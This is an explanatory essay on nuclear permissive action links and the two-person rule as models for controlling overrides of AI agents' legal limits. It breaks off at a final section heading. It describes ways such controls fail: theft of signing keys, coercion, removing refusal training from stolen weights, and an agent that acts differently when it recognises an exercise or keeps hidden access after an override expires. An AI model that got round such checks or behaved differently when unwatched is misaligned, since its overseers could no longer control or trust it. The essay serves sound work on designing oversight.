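# Permissive action links and the two-person rule as models for authorizing overrides of AI agents' legal limits

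## What an override of an AI agent's legal limits is, and how it can go wrong

A permissive action link is a coded lock inside a nuclear weapon that keeps anyone without the right code from arming it. The two-person rule requires two authorized people, each able to detect a wrong act by the other, to be present for a sensitive task. Both exist to keep one person acting alone from misusing a weapon. A similar problem may arise with AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision. Some legal scholars want these agents, especially those that work for governments, to refuse illegal actions even under orders. A government that adopted this idea might want to override the refusal in an emergency, and whoever could override it would hold a power that others might steal, extort or abuse. Permissive action links and the two-person rule are possible models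 for guarding that power, as are cryptographic methods for splitting a secret among several people.

### Law-following AI

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as loyal if it consistently acts for the benefit of its principal, the person or body it serves, and on the principal's instructions. This doesn't settle what the agent will do if the principal orders a crime, or if a crime would be the quickest way to carry out an innocent order. The paper calls an agent an "AI henchman" if it obeys the law when that is useful, as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit, and otherwise breaks it for its principal. A law-following AI also serves its principal but refuses to break the law.

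Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) defines a law-following agent as one that refuses both illegal orders and illegal means of carrying out lawful ones. Human agents are in roughly the same position, since the law of agency obliges them to obey only lawful instructions. O'Keefe and colleagues expect an AI agent to read statutes and cases as lawyers do, reason about them, and consult human lawyers in hard cases, rather than have engineers translate a fixed list of rules into code. They are unsure which laws should bind the agent, but give priority to the central parts of criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law. They also concede that current training methods give no strong guarantee that an agent will follow the law, which matters here because a lock on the override protects little if the agent breaks the law without an override.

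O'Keefe and colleagues argue most strongly for legal limits on agents that exercise government power. Such agents might start legal proceedings, read tax records and intelligence, break into protected computers, steer military drones, or even give orders to soldiers. The usual deterrents would have little effect on them. A human official who breaks the law risks prosecution and, where immunity rules allow, a civil suit, but software has no personal liability to fear. In one of their examples, a prison warden punishes a disrespectful prisoner by forging a physician's note that tells the pharmacist to withhold the prisoner's medicine, and the prisoner's eyesight is permanently damaged. The prisoner can sue a human warden under a federal civil-rights statute, and the state will probably pay. If the warden were an AI agent, the prisoner would have no one to sue, because the statute applies only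 to a "person", the state in the example has sovereign immunity, and the medical staff were themselves deceived. Lawfare reports that few participants at the 2025 workshop disputed that liability would deter a government's AI agents less than it deters human officials, though they disagreed about how well liability would work on private firms.

Another argument for legal limits is political. A would-be dictator needs soldiers, police and civil servants, any of whom may refuse to go along, and a workforce of loyal AI agents would remove that check. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a president in 2032 who is losing an election and secretly orders a team of military cyber agents to kill the opposing candidate. The agents hack the candidate's self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. Because the unlawful order comes from the top of the chain of command, legal limits on the agents would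 not have prevented the killing if the president alone could lift them.

### Exceptions, waivers and emergencies

*Law-Following AI* contains no override, waiver or emergency procedure. The paper is open to letting an agent run some legal risk, and it asks when an agent should be capable of actions that the agent predicts may be unlawful. Its answer is "probably not 'never'", at least for some laws, partly because nobody expects perfect compliance and partly because legal systems need some disobedience to evolve. The agent would use this leeway on its own judgement, without an official granting it case by case.

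The sample statutory duties include a ban on knowingly possessing an AI agent that is not law-following, "except under the following circumstances", but the article leaves the circumstances blank. Such an exception would excuse the owner of an agent that is not law-following, without lifting any limit on a law-following agent. The closest the article comes to an emergency rule is a footnote quoting *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, for the idea that military AI systems facing an ambiguous constitutional crisis could either follow their best reading of the law or stay out of the crisis and leave it to the human military.

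The US president can issue interpretations of law that bind the executive branch. If government AI agents had to accept them, a president could get past a limit without an override by declaring the act lawful. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether requiring agents to sometimes refuse such interpretations would intrude on the president's authority, but they do not answer.

The workshop proceedings, published in May 2026, describe no override procedure either. Developers already tell their models to keep within the law. O'Keefe and colleagues cite the constitution that Anthropic uses to train its model Claude and the early 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave. But neither the article nor the proceedings mentions a developer or government that runs an override needing several parties' approval. This is weak evidence that none exists, because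 neither work surveys deployed systems and a state would have good reason to keep such a mechanism secret.

### An example, and the steps of an override

Suppose a government agency uses a law-following AI agent to defend its network. An intruder begins erasing the agency's records, and the agent traces the commands to a server that belongs to a private company. The company's owner doesn't know about the attack and doesn't answer the phone. The agent has blocked traffic and disconnected machines, but the erasure continues. It could stop the attack only by breaking into the company's server and shutting down the program that sends the commands. The law forbids the break-in, so the agent refuses to do it, even though its order to defend the network is lawful.

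An override is an authorized, limited suspension of one or more of an AI agent's legal limits. For example, it might permit one agent to enter a particular server and disable a particular program within the next two hours. A time limit alone is not enough, because an agent freed from every law for two hours could be used to commit crimes during that time.

An override changes what the agent will do but doesn't change the law, so the officials who approve the break-in may still be held responsible for it. If a warrant or statute had authorized the entry, it would be lawful, and a law-following agent that learned of this should go ahead without an override. An agent may also refuse to do something legal because it has misread the law. In that case officials should correct its reading, but if they are in a hurry they may well use the override instead. They may also disagree about whether the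 agent has misread the law.

Putting an override into effect takes three steps, which discussions of emergency powers easily confuse. First, someone with authority has to decide that the break-in is justified. Next, the decision has to reach the agent, or the software around it, with proof that it is genuine. That proof could be a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone with the matching public key can check. Finally, the technical restriction has to be lifted, so that a program that blocked connections to the private server now allows them, or the AI model accepts an instruction it would otherwise refuse. Nuclear control has a counterpart for each step: a leader's decision, the authenticated message that carries the order, and the code that unlocks the weapon.

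Any of the steps can succeed while another fails. Officials may make a good decision but be unable to prove they made it, because anyone who can type into the agent's instructions can also type that the director has approved. Even if the proof is sound, the agent may refuse because of its training. The most dangerous failure is a technical step that works without any decision. An administrator who can switch off the blocking program already holds part or all of the override, no matter who is officially required to approve it.

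### Theft, coercion and insiders

The network-defence example can also show how someone might misuse an override. Suppose first that the agency's director approves overrides alone, with a signing key on a laptop. The intruder who is erasing the records has been inside the network for weeks and has copied the key. The intruder now signs an override that permits the agent to break into a hospital's server. The signature is valid even though no official approved the override, so the government's own agent carries out the next attack. Because the original key is still in place, the director may first hear of the theft from the hospital. Such a theft is easier because officials consider this sort of override when someone hostile is already in the network, which may also carry the approvals.

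Someone with the authority to approve an override can be coerced into approving it, and the signature will still be valid. For example, a stranger might phone the director, describe the school that the director's daughter attends, and dictate the address of a server. If the director then signs with the correct key, no check on the signature can distinguish this approval from one given freely.

Pressure can also come from superiors, without any threat of violence. If the agents in the campaign bus story refused, the president would turn next to whoever could override the refusal, and a president can dismiss many of the officials who might hold that power. O'Keefe and colleagues see a related danger in the courts. If a single district judge could change how every law-following agent interprets the law, the judiciary would face more pressure to use that power as the stakes rose. They suggest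 sending such disputes first to a panel of district judges chosen at random from around the country. They propose this for disputes over what the law means, and a panel that takes time to hear arguments would be of little use to an agency whose records are disappearing. Still, the idea behind it, that several people are harder to pressure if nobody can name them in advance, also applies to overrides.

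An insider who holds part of the power to approve an override may be able to misuse it without theft or threats. Suppose the agency now requires two officials to approve. One of them, the head of network defence, wants to find out who has been leaking to a newspaper, and so signs and files a request that falsely describes the newspaper's server as the source of an attack. The second official sees only the written request, trusts it, and signs as well. The second official could have stopped the abuse only with an independent way to check where the attack came from. This is one argument for proposals that would draw approvals from several institutions.

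The forged note in the prison example has the same structure. The warden has real authority over the prison, forges only the authority that belongs to the physician, and leaves honest staff to do the rest.

### The override that comes too late

Each lock or signature added to guard against theft, coercion or insider abuse gives a justified override another way to fail. Suppose that, on the night of the attack, any reasonable official would approve the break-in. The first approver signs within ten minutes, but the second is on a flight. A deputy may stand in but has never used the signing device, and the agency's lawyer wants to see the evidence first. Approval arrives at dawn, after the last of the records has gone. If the permission then stays valid, it does harm by leaving a private server open to the agent when there is no attack left to stop.

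Lawfare describes a military case with a similar harm. An autonomous weapon that applies the laws of war too cautiously may refuse to engage a lawful target and so endanger the allied troops who depend on it. A slow approval could endanger them in the same way, but here the cause is the agent's legal judgement.

Specialists in nuclear weapons call this conflict the always/never dilemma, a term from the political scientist Peter Feaver. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* summarizes it as the requirement that a weapon always launch when a legitimate authority orders it and never launch without a legal order. In testimony to the US Senate, Feaver (2017) called the dilemma central to nuclear command and control and warned that it had no simple solutions, since any fix may have unintended effects that emerge only after thorough exercises of the system. According to the Nautilus Institute's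 *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, weapons kept ready to launch immediately are more likely to go off inadvertently, while weapons under heavy safeguards are more likely to be lost or disabled in a crisis. Some states may therefore shift the balance between readiness and safeguards as a crisis unfolds, which the Nautilus Institute's *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* links to the risk of unauthorized and inadvertent use.

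Another response is to give the authority in advance. Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, take their title from a formerly top-secret instruction to the US military, issued under a presidential authorization of May 1957, on using nuclear weapons when there was no time to wait for a specific decision. They compare that arrangement with the situation of cyber defenders, who may also need authority before an attack. The agency's AI agent would have an override already in force when the intruder arrived. This would remove the delay, but no human would check who owns the particular server before the agent acted.

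The dilemma is somewhat less severe for an AI agent than for a missile. In nuclear deterrence, the "always" half matters because an enemy who doubts that the weapons will work has less reason to hold back. A network-defence agent can still do most of its job with its limits in place. It can restore backups, keep trying to reach the server's owner, and help officials apply for a warrant. A missed override will usually be far less serious than a missed launch order, so designers can lean towards "never". But they can lean only so far, because attackers who learn that the agent stops at privately owned machines, and that permission to go further takes until morning, have a strong reason to attack from private servers at night.

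## Permissive action links: the code lock inside a nuclear weapon

The United States faced the always/never dilemma at its allies' air bases. In the 1950s it feared a Soviet armoured invasion of Western Europe, but keeping a large enough army there was politically impossible. It turned to nuclear weapons instead and placed some of them with NATO allies, as the computer scientist Bellovin (2004) recounts in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*. By law only the president could authorize their use, but an ally's pilot might be sitting a few feet from a weapon.

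At bases in Germany and Turkey, an American inspection team found aircraft ready to take off at the first warning, with working nuclear weapons on board and foreign pilots in the cockpits. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When asked how he would stop a pilot who decided to take off, the sentry at the German base said he would shoot the pilot. Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, told him to shoot the bomb instead. The team judged the arrangement inadequate and possibly illegal.

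In a 1961 memo, Agnew proposed a coded switch. Designers would put a small decoder in a hard-to-reach part of the weapon, which would keep the arming circuits disconnected until someone entered the right code. An ally could then hold a weapon without being able to use it.

### Kennedy's order and the generals

President John F. Kennedy doubted that the existing arrangements were lawful. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified records, he and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, halted weapons deliveries to allies until there were plans to install locks. On 6 June 1962, in *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160*, Kennedy ordered locks for all nuclear weapons sent to NATO commands, including those held by American troops.

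The order was based on a memo from Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, who described four possible aims for such a lock, each technically harder than the one before. The first was to stop a single deranged person. The second was to meet the legal and political requirements of American control, and the third was to prevent American or allied troops from using weapons without permission in a crisis or in battle. The fourth was to make a weapon useless to an organized group or foreign power that had seized it. Wiesner thought the available equipment would probably stop individuals and would deter troops. Making a seized weapon useless would need more research, because the weapon would have to destroy itself if someone tried to bypass the lock.

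Wiesner also responded to concerns about readiness by saying that headquarters could keep the codes at any level of command and, if necessary, give them to the American officer guarding the weapon. The weapon would then be as ready as it had been without a lock, but no better protected.

This did not satisfy the military. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that no single device could improve both safety and readiness, and they thought readiness mattered more. Bellovin (2025), in *When your security is too secure*, writes that senior generals also thought Kennedy too young and too liberal and resented the order as a sign that he distrusted them, although it was really prompted by concern about host countries and about bases that enemy troops might overrun. They accepted the locks when they realized that they could move locked weapons closer to the front, since Soviet troops who captured one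 would be unable to fire it. Government agencies might accept a lock on overrides for a similar reason, if it persuaded a legislature to let their AI agents work on more sensitive networks.

Even so, installation was slow. Wiesner had estimated in his memo that the largest version of the program would be complete by August 1964. But in 1974, while two NATO members, presumably Greece and Turkey, were fighting, the US secretary of defense learned that many of the smaller weapons in the region still had no PALs and that some local commanders wanted to get hold of the weapons. Installing the remaining PALs took two more years.

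### The types of lock

Most technical details of PALs are secret, but public sources give a fair idea of what the locks can do. The Department of State's *Control Systems and Combination Locks* (1975) calls them supplements to "administrative controls", meaning they backed up guards and procedures. Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Principles of Nuclear Weapons Security and Safety* (1997) lists the early combination locks and five lettered categories, with no category E. The following description draws on that list and other public accounts.

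| Type | Code | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Combination lock | Three digits at first, later four or five | Mechanical; blocks access to something the crew needs for arming |
| CAT A | One four-digit code | Electromechanical switch for missiles; the crew plugs in a portable device |
| CAT B | One four-digit code | Works from an aircraft cockpit; the crew can check the code, change it, or relock the weapon; later versions limit wrong tries |
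| CAT C | One six-digit code | Limited tries, then lockout |
| CAT D | Several six-digit codes | Limited tries; different codes for different groups of weapons, for training and for disabling |
| CAT F | Several 12-digit codes | Similar to CAT D |

A four-digit code has 10,000 possibilities. At one try a minute, someone alone with the weapon could go through all of them in a week. A 12-digit code would take almost two million years. Limiting the number of tries makes even a short code hard to guess. If a lock with a single six-digit code allowed ten tries, a guesser would have one chance in 100,000. CAT D gives up some of that protection for flexibility by accepting any of six codes, so ten guesses would have about one chance in 17,000 of succeeding.

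A commander can unlock a chosen group of weapons with one message and leave the others locked. A training code produces a realistic response in an exercise without unlocking anything, and other codes disable the weapon. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) lists this command disablement separately from the permissive action link (PAL), as a feature that makes critical parts of the warhead inoperable.

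### The same features on an AI override

Limiting the number of tries, as permissive action links do, would work poorly for overrides of AI agents' legal limits. A digital signature is far too long to guess, so locking the system after a few invalid signatures would add almost no protection. It would also let anyone able to send invalid signatures lock the agency out of its own override. General Thomas Power, a commander of the US bomber and missile force, raised a similar worry about a mechanism for recalling or destroying missiles. Amida's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* quotes his fear that knowledgeable agents could use it to "dud" the weapons.

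A limit makes more sense for attempts at persuasion. Someone without a valid override may reword an illegal request a hundred times, hoping the AI model will accept one version. If one approver refuses a request, an official may also take it to others. Counting and reporting these attempts would expose both tactics. The count is reliable only while the agency runs the model, because someone who steals a copy can reset the count.

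Codes are easier to change in software than in weapons. In the network-defence example, the intruder who copied the director's signing key could use it only until the agency replaced it. But whoever can replace the key can also issue overrides, so the agency has to guard that power as carefully as the key itself.

Scoped codes are only a partial model for AI overrides. A CAT D code selects which weapons to unlock but doesn't control where the crew drops them. An override for an AI agent has to be much narrower. A policy gate, a program outside the AI model that permits or blocks each of the agent's actions, could check whether an action stays within the server, program and time limit specified in the override. Checking whether the action serves the authorized purpose is much harder.

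*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses ways for the United States to assure rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, including weapons that work only in response to an attack. Such a weapon must determine whether an attack is under way, and both its owner and the enemy have reasons to deceive it. A weapon that works only within certain borders only needs to determine its own position, which is easier to do and harder to fake. By the same logic, "enter this server before 3 a.m." is a workable limit, while "do whatever is necessary to stop the attack" lets the agent, or whoever feeds it information, decide how far the override goes.

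Relocking looks like an improvement on the original because an override can expire without anyone having to act, but expiry doesn't undo what an AI agent did during the override. Control of nuclear forces is weakest once use has begun. According to War on the Rocks, US safeguards concentrate on the period before the president authorizes use, and unauthorized launches become harder to prevent after a first limited strike. An AI agent could similarly become harder to control once an override begins. During its two hours on the company's server, it may copy passwords, open a hidden route back in, or start other programs that keep running, and it would keep whatever it had gained after the override expired. A useful relocking procedure would therefore have to include a clean-up and a check that it worked.

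Exercise codes are worth keeping, because an agency that has never rehearsed an override might not discover a fault, such as a dead battery in the deputy's signing device, until an attack. An exercise message could go through every approver and reach the policy gate, which would report success but leave the block in place. This would test the people and the gate, but it would test the agent less well, because an agent that can recognize an exercise may behave differently in a real override.

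The disabling code corresponds to shutting the agent down. Disabling a nuclear weapon keeps an enemy from using it. Shutting down an agent on a network under attack also removes a defender, so an intruder might try to trigger the shutdown.

### Picking the lock and bypassing it

A thief can pick a lock by finding its code or bypass it by getting around the mechanism. Longer codes and limited tries stop only picking. PAL designers thought from the start that bypassing was harder to prevent.

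The first PALs were attached to a weapon's circuits, and designers recognized that a capable person could wire around them. They moved the lock deep inside the weapon, so that reaching it meant taking the weapon apart. On some early models they also disguised the switch, so that nobody without the manual would know what it was for. From 1961, scientists at the Livermore laboratory worked on making the weapon useless if anyone interfered with the lock, instead of trying to make the lock indestructible. By 1964 they had shown that this could work. In CAT D and CAT F weapons, which use the idea, tampering or entering too many wrong codes disables the weapon until the factory rebuilds it.

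It is hard for outsiders to judge how well PALs work. Peter Stein and Peter Feaver reported in 1987 that experts believed a thief with the drawings and the skills of a national laboratory still could not set off a PAL-equipped weapon without the code. The Department of Defense describes PALs more modestly in its manual, as devices that "delay" deliberate unauthorized acts and work alongside guards, procedures and tamper sensors.

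The main weakness of a code lock for AI agents is that it can be bypassed. Patell and Guest note that anyone with access to a model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its behaviour, can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse requests. If trained refusal is a law-following agent's only protection, someone who steals the weights can remove its legal limits without an authorized override.

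Making tampering destructive would not help much either. A thief can copy a stolen model before tampering with it and discard the copies that fail, whereas one mistake can ruin a stolen warhead, which the thief cannot rebuild. Hardware built to run only unaltered models might restore some of the protection, but Patell and Guest cite an estimate that one family of such mechanisms could take several years to develop.

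Bellovin's lesson from PALs is that designers should find the one path every use has to take and block it, which suggests a better place for the lock. In the network-defence example, the agent's traffic has to leave the agency's network to reach the company's server. A policy gate at the network's only exit could stop that traffic even if someone had retrained the model or prompted it to break in. The gate would need protection from both the agent and its administrators, and the agency would have to be sure that the network had no other exit.

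Even then, the gate protects less than a PAL does. It controls what this agent can do with the agency's passwords, data and connections, but someone who runs a copy of the model elsewhere avoids it. Patell and Guest suggest that the government could require monitoring and audits whenever someone removes a model's guarantees, and minimize access to such models. Those are sensible rules for unlocked copies, but they resemble the guards and procedures that PALs were meant to supplement.

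### The order and the code

According to War on the Rocks, nuclear forces use an authentication code to show that an order, or authorization message, comes from someone entitled to give it, and a separate enabling code to unlock the missile or warhead.

The card that US presidents carry is used for authorization. Jimmy Carter's once went to the cleaners, and the FBI accidentally took Ronald Reagan's after he was shot. Bellovin notes that the president's codes are not PAL codes, so nobody could have unlocked a warhead with the codes on either card. PAL codes are distributed more widely. Air force bases hold them in encrypted form, but individual weapons commanders do not have them.

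Donald Cotter, writing in 1987 about peacetime nuclear operations, described the tradeoff behind this arrangement. Keeping the codes in too many places makes them easier to steal or misuse, but if too few places hold them, an enemy can destroy those places and leave the surviving weapons locked. Cotter reported that the planners gave high priority to keeping the force usable after an attack, and that their scheme let commanders pass codes on quickly and take back control as a crisis subsided.

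Encryption makes the choice less stark. A base can store an enabling code that it cannot read until higher command sends a key. Bellovin suggests that the authorization message could carry both the key and a digital signature, but he notes that some radio links to submerged submarines deliver only about one bit a minute. An agency with an ordinary network connection does not have this problem. It could keep encrypted enabling codes at several sites, in case it lost one, and send the key only with a signed override.

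A software policy gate that opens as soon as it verifies the director's signature is quick and easy to build, but it makes the signature both the order and the enabling code. The intruder with the copied key would then need nothing else. Keeping the two separate requires a second person or machine to hold the enabling code and release it only for a valid order. This adds a delay, and it fails if the second holder is on the same compromised network.

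### The dispute over eight zeros

Even a lock that no thief can open can fail if its users leave it unlocked. The best-known example concerns Minuteman, an American missile launched from a silo by crews in underground control centers. Kennedy's 1962 order covered weapons in NATO commands and did not settle what to do about these missiles. In the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963), officials put off a decision until they had a feasibility report. Minuteman later had a coded lock on its launch system, a different device from a PAL inside a warhead but with a similar purpose.

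Bruce Blair served in the Air Force from 1972 to 1974. According to the National Park Service, he spent part of that time as launch officer for ten Minuteman missiles, with backup responsibility for 40 more. In a 2004 essay, Blair claimed that the Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, had set the unlock code to 00000000 because it worried more about delays to a wartime launch than about an unauthorized launch. The story spread, and a congressional committee asked whether it was true. The military replied that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman missile, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014). According to Commonplace Facts (2020), the military added that unlocking and launching are separate processes and that the launch codes are not stored in the control centers.

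Blair (2015) answered with Air Force documents. A 1973 Minuteman manual gives 00000000 as the normal setting of the code switches on the unlocking panel. The launch checklist had a step for turning the enable switch but none for entering a code. By March 1978, a new panel had a different normal setting, and the checklist had a step for inserting an unlock code before turning the switch.

This is good evidence, but it leaves a gap. The manual describes "normal conditions", and Blair relies on memory and the missing step in the checklist for what crews would have done in wartime. The Air Force may also have meant that the zeros were a switch position and not a code, which would make its denial narrowly true. The more important evidence doesn't depend on the digits. Blair quotes the Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977, which describes a plan to end the control centers' "independent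 launch capability" by removing the enable code from them. A new panel would unlock the missiles only after the crew received a code from outside, in the message authorizing launch. Until then, the crews the lock was supposed to restrain had what they needed to open it.

The Strategic Air Command made the change to save money. It wanted to use fewer crews, who would have more frequent shifts, so it wanted to let one crew member sleep on duty. That relaxed the two-person rule, and a real code made up for it. Blair adds that crews had already been sleeping on duty for years. Like the generals in Europe, the users accepted a working lock once it gave them something they wanted.

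They had some reason for their earlier attitude. US Strategic Command still measures the probability that crews who receive a valid order will complete every step needed to commit a weapon, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026). Adding a step that crews might get wrong lowers that figure, with no offset for any unauthorized launch the step prevents.

An agency that judges its network defenders by how fast they stop attacks would create the same incentive. Staff might keep renewing a two-hour override so that it never lapses. An approver might sign blank authorizations before a holiday, or leave the signing key in a shared folder. An inspector who checked only that the lock was installed would miss all of this. Blair recalled that his crews even had a checklist that told them to make sure the panel was still set to zeros.

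One remedy is to take the codes away from the people who want to open the lock. According to Air Force Global Strike Command, the National Security Agency and US Strategic Command now supply the codes for enabling and launching Minuteman missiles. An outside body could issue the keys for AI overrides in the same way. It could also count how many overrides are in force at any time, because an agency that has had one running every day for a month has in effect repealed the limit.

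### Whom the lock constrains

Patell and Guest cite PALs as evidence that a state can credibly lock some of its weapons. But they add that PALs constrain whether an individual can launch a weapon, not whether the military as a whole can. The military has the codes and can send them to its crews whenever its leaders decide to.

None of Wiesner's four aims for the locks was to restrain a president, and the locks strengthened the president's control over allies, generals and crews. A government that copied them for its AI agents would get the same result. If the lock was hard to bypass, neither a cyber officer acting alone nor a thief with a stolen laptop could lift the agents' legal limits. But a president who wanted the opposing candidate dead could order the release of the codes. Even if the codes were out of reach, a government that controls the development of its own agents could have someone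 build new agents without legal limits. Stopping the president from using the override would require giving at least one necessary code to someone the president can neither command nor dismiss.

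## The two-person rule in nuclear forces

A code lock does not protect against the people who hold the code. The two-person rule partly addresses this by not letting anyone be alone with a nuclear weapon or its controls. It is meant to protect against a single officer, technician or guard who makes a mistake or turns hostile.

### What the rule requires

A 1996 Department of Defense safety manual requires at least two authorized people to be present during any operation with a nuclear weapon, unless a specific safety rule allows an exception. Both must be able to detect an incorrect or unauthorized procedure in the task. The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013), which calls the rule the Two-Person Concept, also requires team members to take "immediate, positive steps" to stop a wrong act and to report it at once.

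Two people don't satisfy the two-person rule just by being in the same building. The Air Force marks out "no-lone zones" around weapons and critical parts. Leaving one person alone in a zone with the opportunity to tamper with a weapon is a violation, even if that person touches nothing. A short absence is acceptable if it creates no such opportunity. For example, a member of a larger team may use a lavatory inside the zone if it gives no access to the weapon. A guard who controls the entrance can't count as the second person for someone working inside. Two people who both have only interim certification can't form a team.

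People sometimes confuse the rule with split knowledge, in which each of two people knows part of a code. Some early combination locks on nuclear weapons had four digits so that two people could hold half the code each. But someone who knows two of the digits has only 100 combinations left to try, which takes under two hours at one a minute. Split knowledge also stops working once the lock is open, because either person may then leave and neither has to understand what the other is about to do.

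A second signature given later differs from the two-person rule because the second signer judges a document, usually one the first signer wrote, instead of watching the work. The head of network defence in the earlier example got approval this way to break into a newspaper's server. Under a real two-person rule, the second official would have sat beside the head while they traced the attack, and could have noticed that the trail did not lead to the newspaper.

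### Launching a Minuteman missile

The best-known use of the rule is in the underground centers that launch Minuteman missiles, each with a crew of two officers, a commander and a deputy. A military command center turns the president's launch order into a coded message of about 150 characters, which contains the strike plan, the launch time, authentication codes and the codes that unlock the missiles, as Knight-Boyle explains in *All the King's Weapons* (2025). Public accounts describe equipment from different decades, but they agree on the main steps:

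1. An alarm sounds and the crew receives the message.
2. The officers take a sealed card from a locked safe and compare its codes with the authentication codes in the message. If the codes don't match, the order isn't genuine.
3. They enter the number of the strike plan, which gives the missiles their targets, and unlock the missiles with the codes in the message.
4. Each officer straps into a chair at a separate console. In the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday*, which describes a Cold War crew, the commander calls out the codes one character at a time and the deputy verifies and repeats them.
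5. At the set time the officers turn their launch keys together. The keys were 12 feet apart, so one person could not turn both.
6. The key turn counts as one "launch vote". The missiles need a second vote, from another launch center or from an airborne command post.

On current equipment, the crew has to turn a key and three switches at the same moment, according to Wiese's *The myth of the big red button*, an Air Force article. Stars and Stripes (2025) describes two operators who each use both hands, one for each control. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Launching Missiles* says the whole sequence took less than five minutes on the older Minuteman II, and Knight-Boyle estimates that today's missiles could launch as little as two minutes after the order arrives.

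The distance between the keys physically enforces the rule, since an officer who ignores regulations still can't reach both at once. The second vote also protects against a crew in which both officers are willing to break the rule or one has coerced the other.

But the same design also limits what an honest officer can do by refusing. A squadron has 50 missiles and five crews, and votes from any two crews are enough to launch. Knight-Boyle points out that a launch would therefore go ahead even if six of the ten officers refused, but this holds only if the six make up three complete crews. Each crew needs both its members to vote, so four officers refusing in four different crews could leave the squadron with a single vote. Even then, an airborne command post might supply the missing vote, since Wiese reports that the missiles can also accept launch commands from one by radio if every crew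 on the ground is compromised.

A launch center can also try to inhibit a launch, but Wiese notes that several other centers together can override that attempt. One suspicious crew can therefore delay its neighbors' launch but cannot veto it. These rules again reflect the always/never dilemma, since requiring two votes guards against a rogue crew, while letting other crews outvote a reluctant one makes it more likely that a genuine order is carried out.

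Launching from a missile submarine takes a larger group. According to Knight-Boyle, the captain and executive officer take a fire-control key from a safe. The launch reportedly requires the captain, the navigation officer, the missile officer and the launch control officer, and the missiles are ready about 15 minutes after the order arrives. Much of the remaining crew also has work to do before a launch, so a conspiracy would be hard to hide. The crew of a hidden submarine can't easily get a second vote from another vessel, so it makes sense to put more of the checks on board. Still, four officers who live together and serve under one captain are less independent of each other than two crews in separate underground centers.

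In both cases the officers check whether the order is genuine, not whether the president had a good reason to give it. Two officials who approve an override would have to judge the reason as well.

### Screening the people

The two-person rule offers little protection if the second person is drunk, in debt to a foreign intelligence service, or willing to help the first misuse a weapon. The Personnel Reliability Program is meant to keep such people away from nuclear weapons. Its manual, the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), describes the program as protection against insider threats and makes commanders responsible for deciding who is fit for duty.

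ClearanceJobs (2025), a news site about security clearances, lists the program's criteria. Candidates must be dependable, mentally alert and technically proficient, and able to work in an emergency. They also need emotional stability, sound judgement, allegiance to the United States, and "a positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty".

Screening continues after someone is certified. Officials observe people's behavior and may review their medical, police, employment and credit records. The military also tests them for drugs. Everyone in the program must report anything that might affect their own reliability or a colleague's. A commander can suspend someone temporarily, for instance while a prescribed drug impairs their performance, or revoke the certification of someone who no longer meets the standard.

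Wiese writes that the program screens out people who are more likely to attempt a launch without an order, and also people who are less likely to turn their keys when ordered. That suits nuclear deterrence, but it would be a mistake for an agency to choose its override approvers this way, because an approver who never refuses adds nothing to the first person's judgement.

### The exam cheating at Malmstrom

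In January 2014 the Air Force announced that missile officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been cheating on monthly proficiency exams. *Four 'librarians' at core of nuclear cheating ring* (Burns, 2014) reports that the exams tested how well officers handled emergency war orders, the messages used to target and launch missiles.

The investigation grew to 100 officers, nine of whom were cleared, according to the Department of Defense's *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials* (2014). Harper (2014) reported in *9 nuclear missile wing leaders fired; commander resigns* that about half of the base's launch officers were under suspicion. The main inquiry reviewed 88 cases and found evidence to support 79, including cases of officers who only knew about the cheating and kept quiet. The four officers at the center of the ring shared answers in text messages,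 one of which included a photograph of a classified answer. Phone records suggested that the cheating lasted from November 2011 to November 2013. The Air Force removed nine leaders at the base, and the commander of its missile wing resigned.

The affair is only weak evidence that the officers were incompetent. The pass mark was 90 percent, and Lowther, who had served on the investigating team, wrote in *A year later* (2015) that nobody cheated in order to pass. The officers wanted perfect scores because their superiors treated anything less as a failure and used the results to decide promotions. Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson, who ordered the investigation, said that the cheating never endangered the safety or security of the nuclear force.

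The case is stronger evidence about whether officers report one another. The reliability program required these officers to do so, and the two-person rule relies on the same willingness to report a colleague. Yet when Air Force Global Strike Command announced that it had decertified the first 34 officers, the Air Force's chief of staff said that none of them had told their leaders. Investigators found the answers by chance while searching phones in an unrelated drug case.

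If half the officers were involved and the base paired them at random, about a quarter of its crews would have had two officers with the same secret. Hiding a cheat sheet is far less serious than hiding an attempt to misuse a missile, and an officer who did the first might well have reported the second. But the example shows how one source of pressure can compromise both members of a pair, even when each has passed screening separately.

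The Air Force punished the officers and also changed the incentive. Lowther reports that it first made the exams pass/fail and then replaced them with an extra monthly session in a launch simulator, where crews could make mistakes without losing their certification. An agency that wants its approvers to report errors should likewise avoid ending their careers over individual mistakes.

Lapses also occurred outside Malmstrom. A U.S. Air Force investigation found that in August 2007 a bomber wing had permitted an unauthorized transfer of nuclear warheads from North Dakota to Louisiana, in violation of safety rules. Blair obtained a list of nearly 1,500 reportable incidents involving Air Force nuclear weapons between 2009 and 2013. Many were equipment failures, so the total is weak evidence about the two-person rule, but some were deliberate violations of safety rules.

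### Two officials and one AI agent

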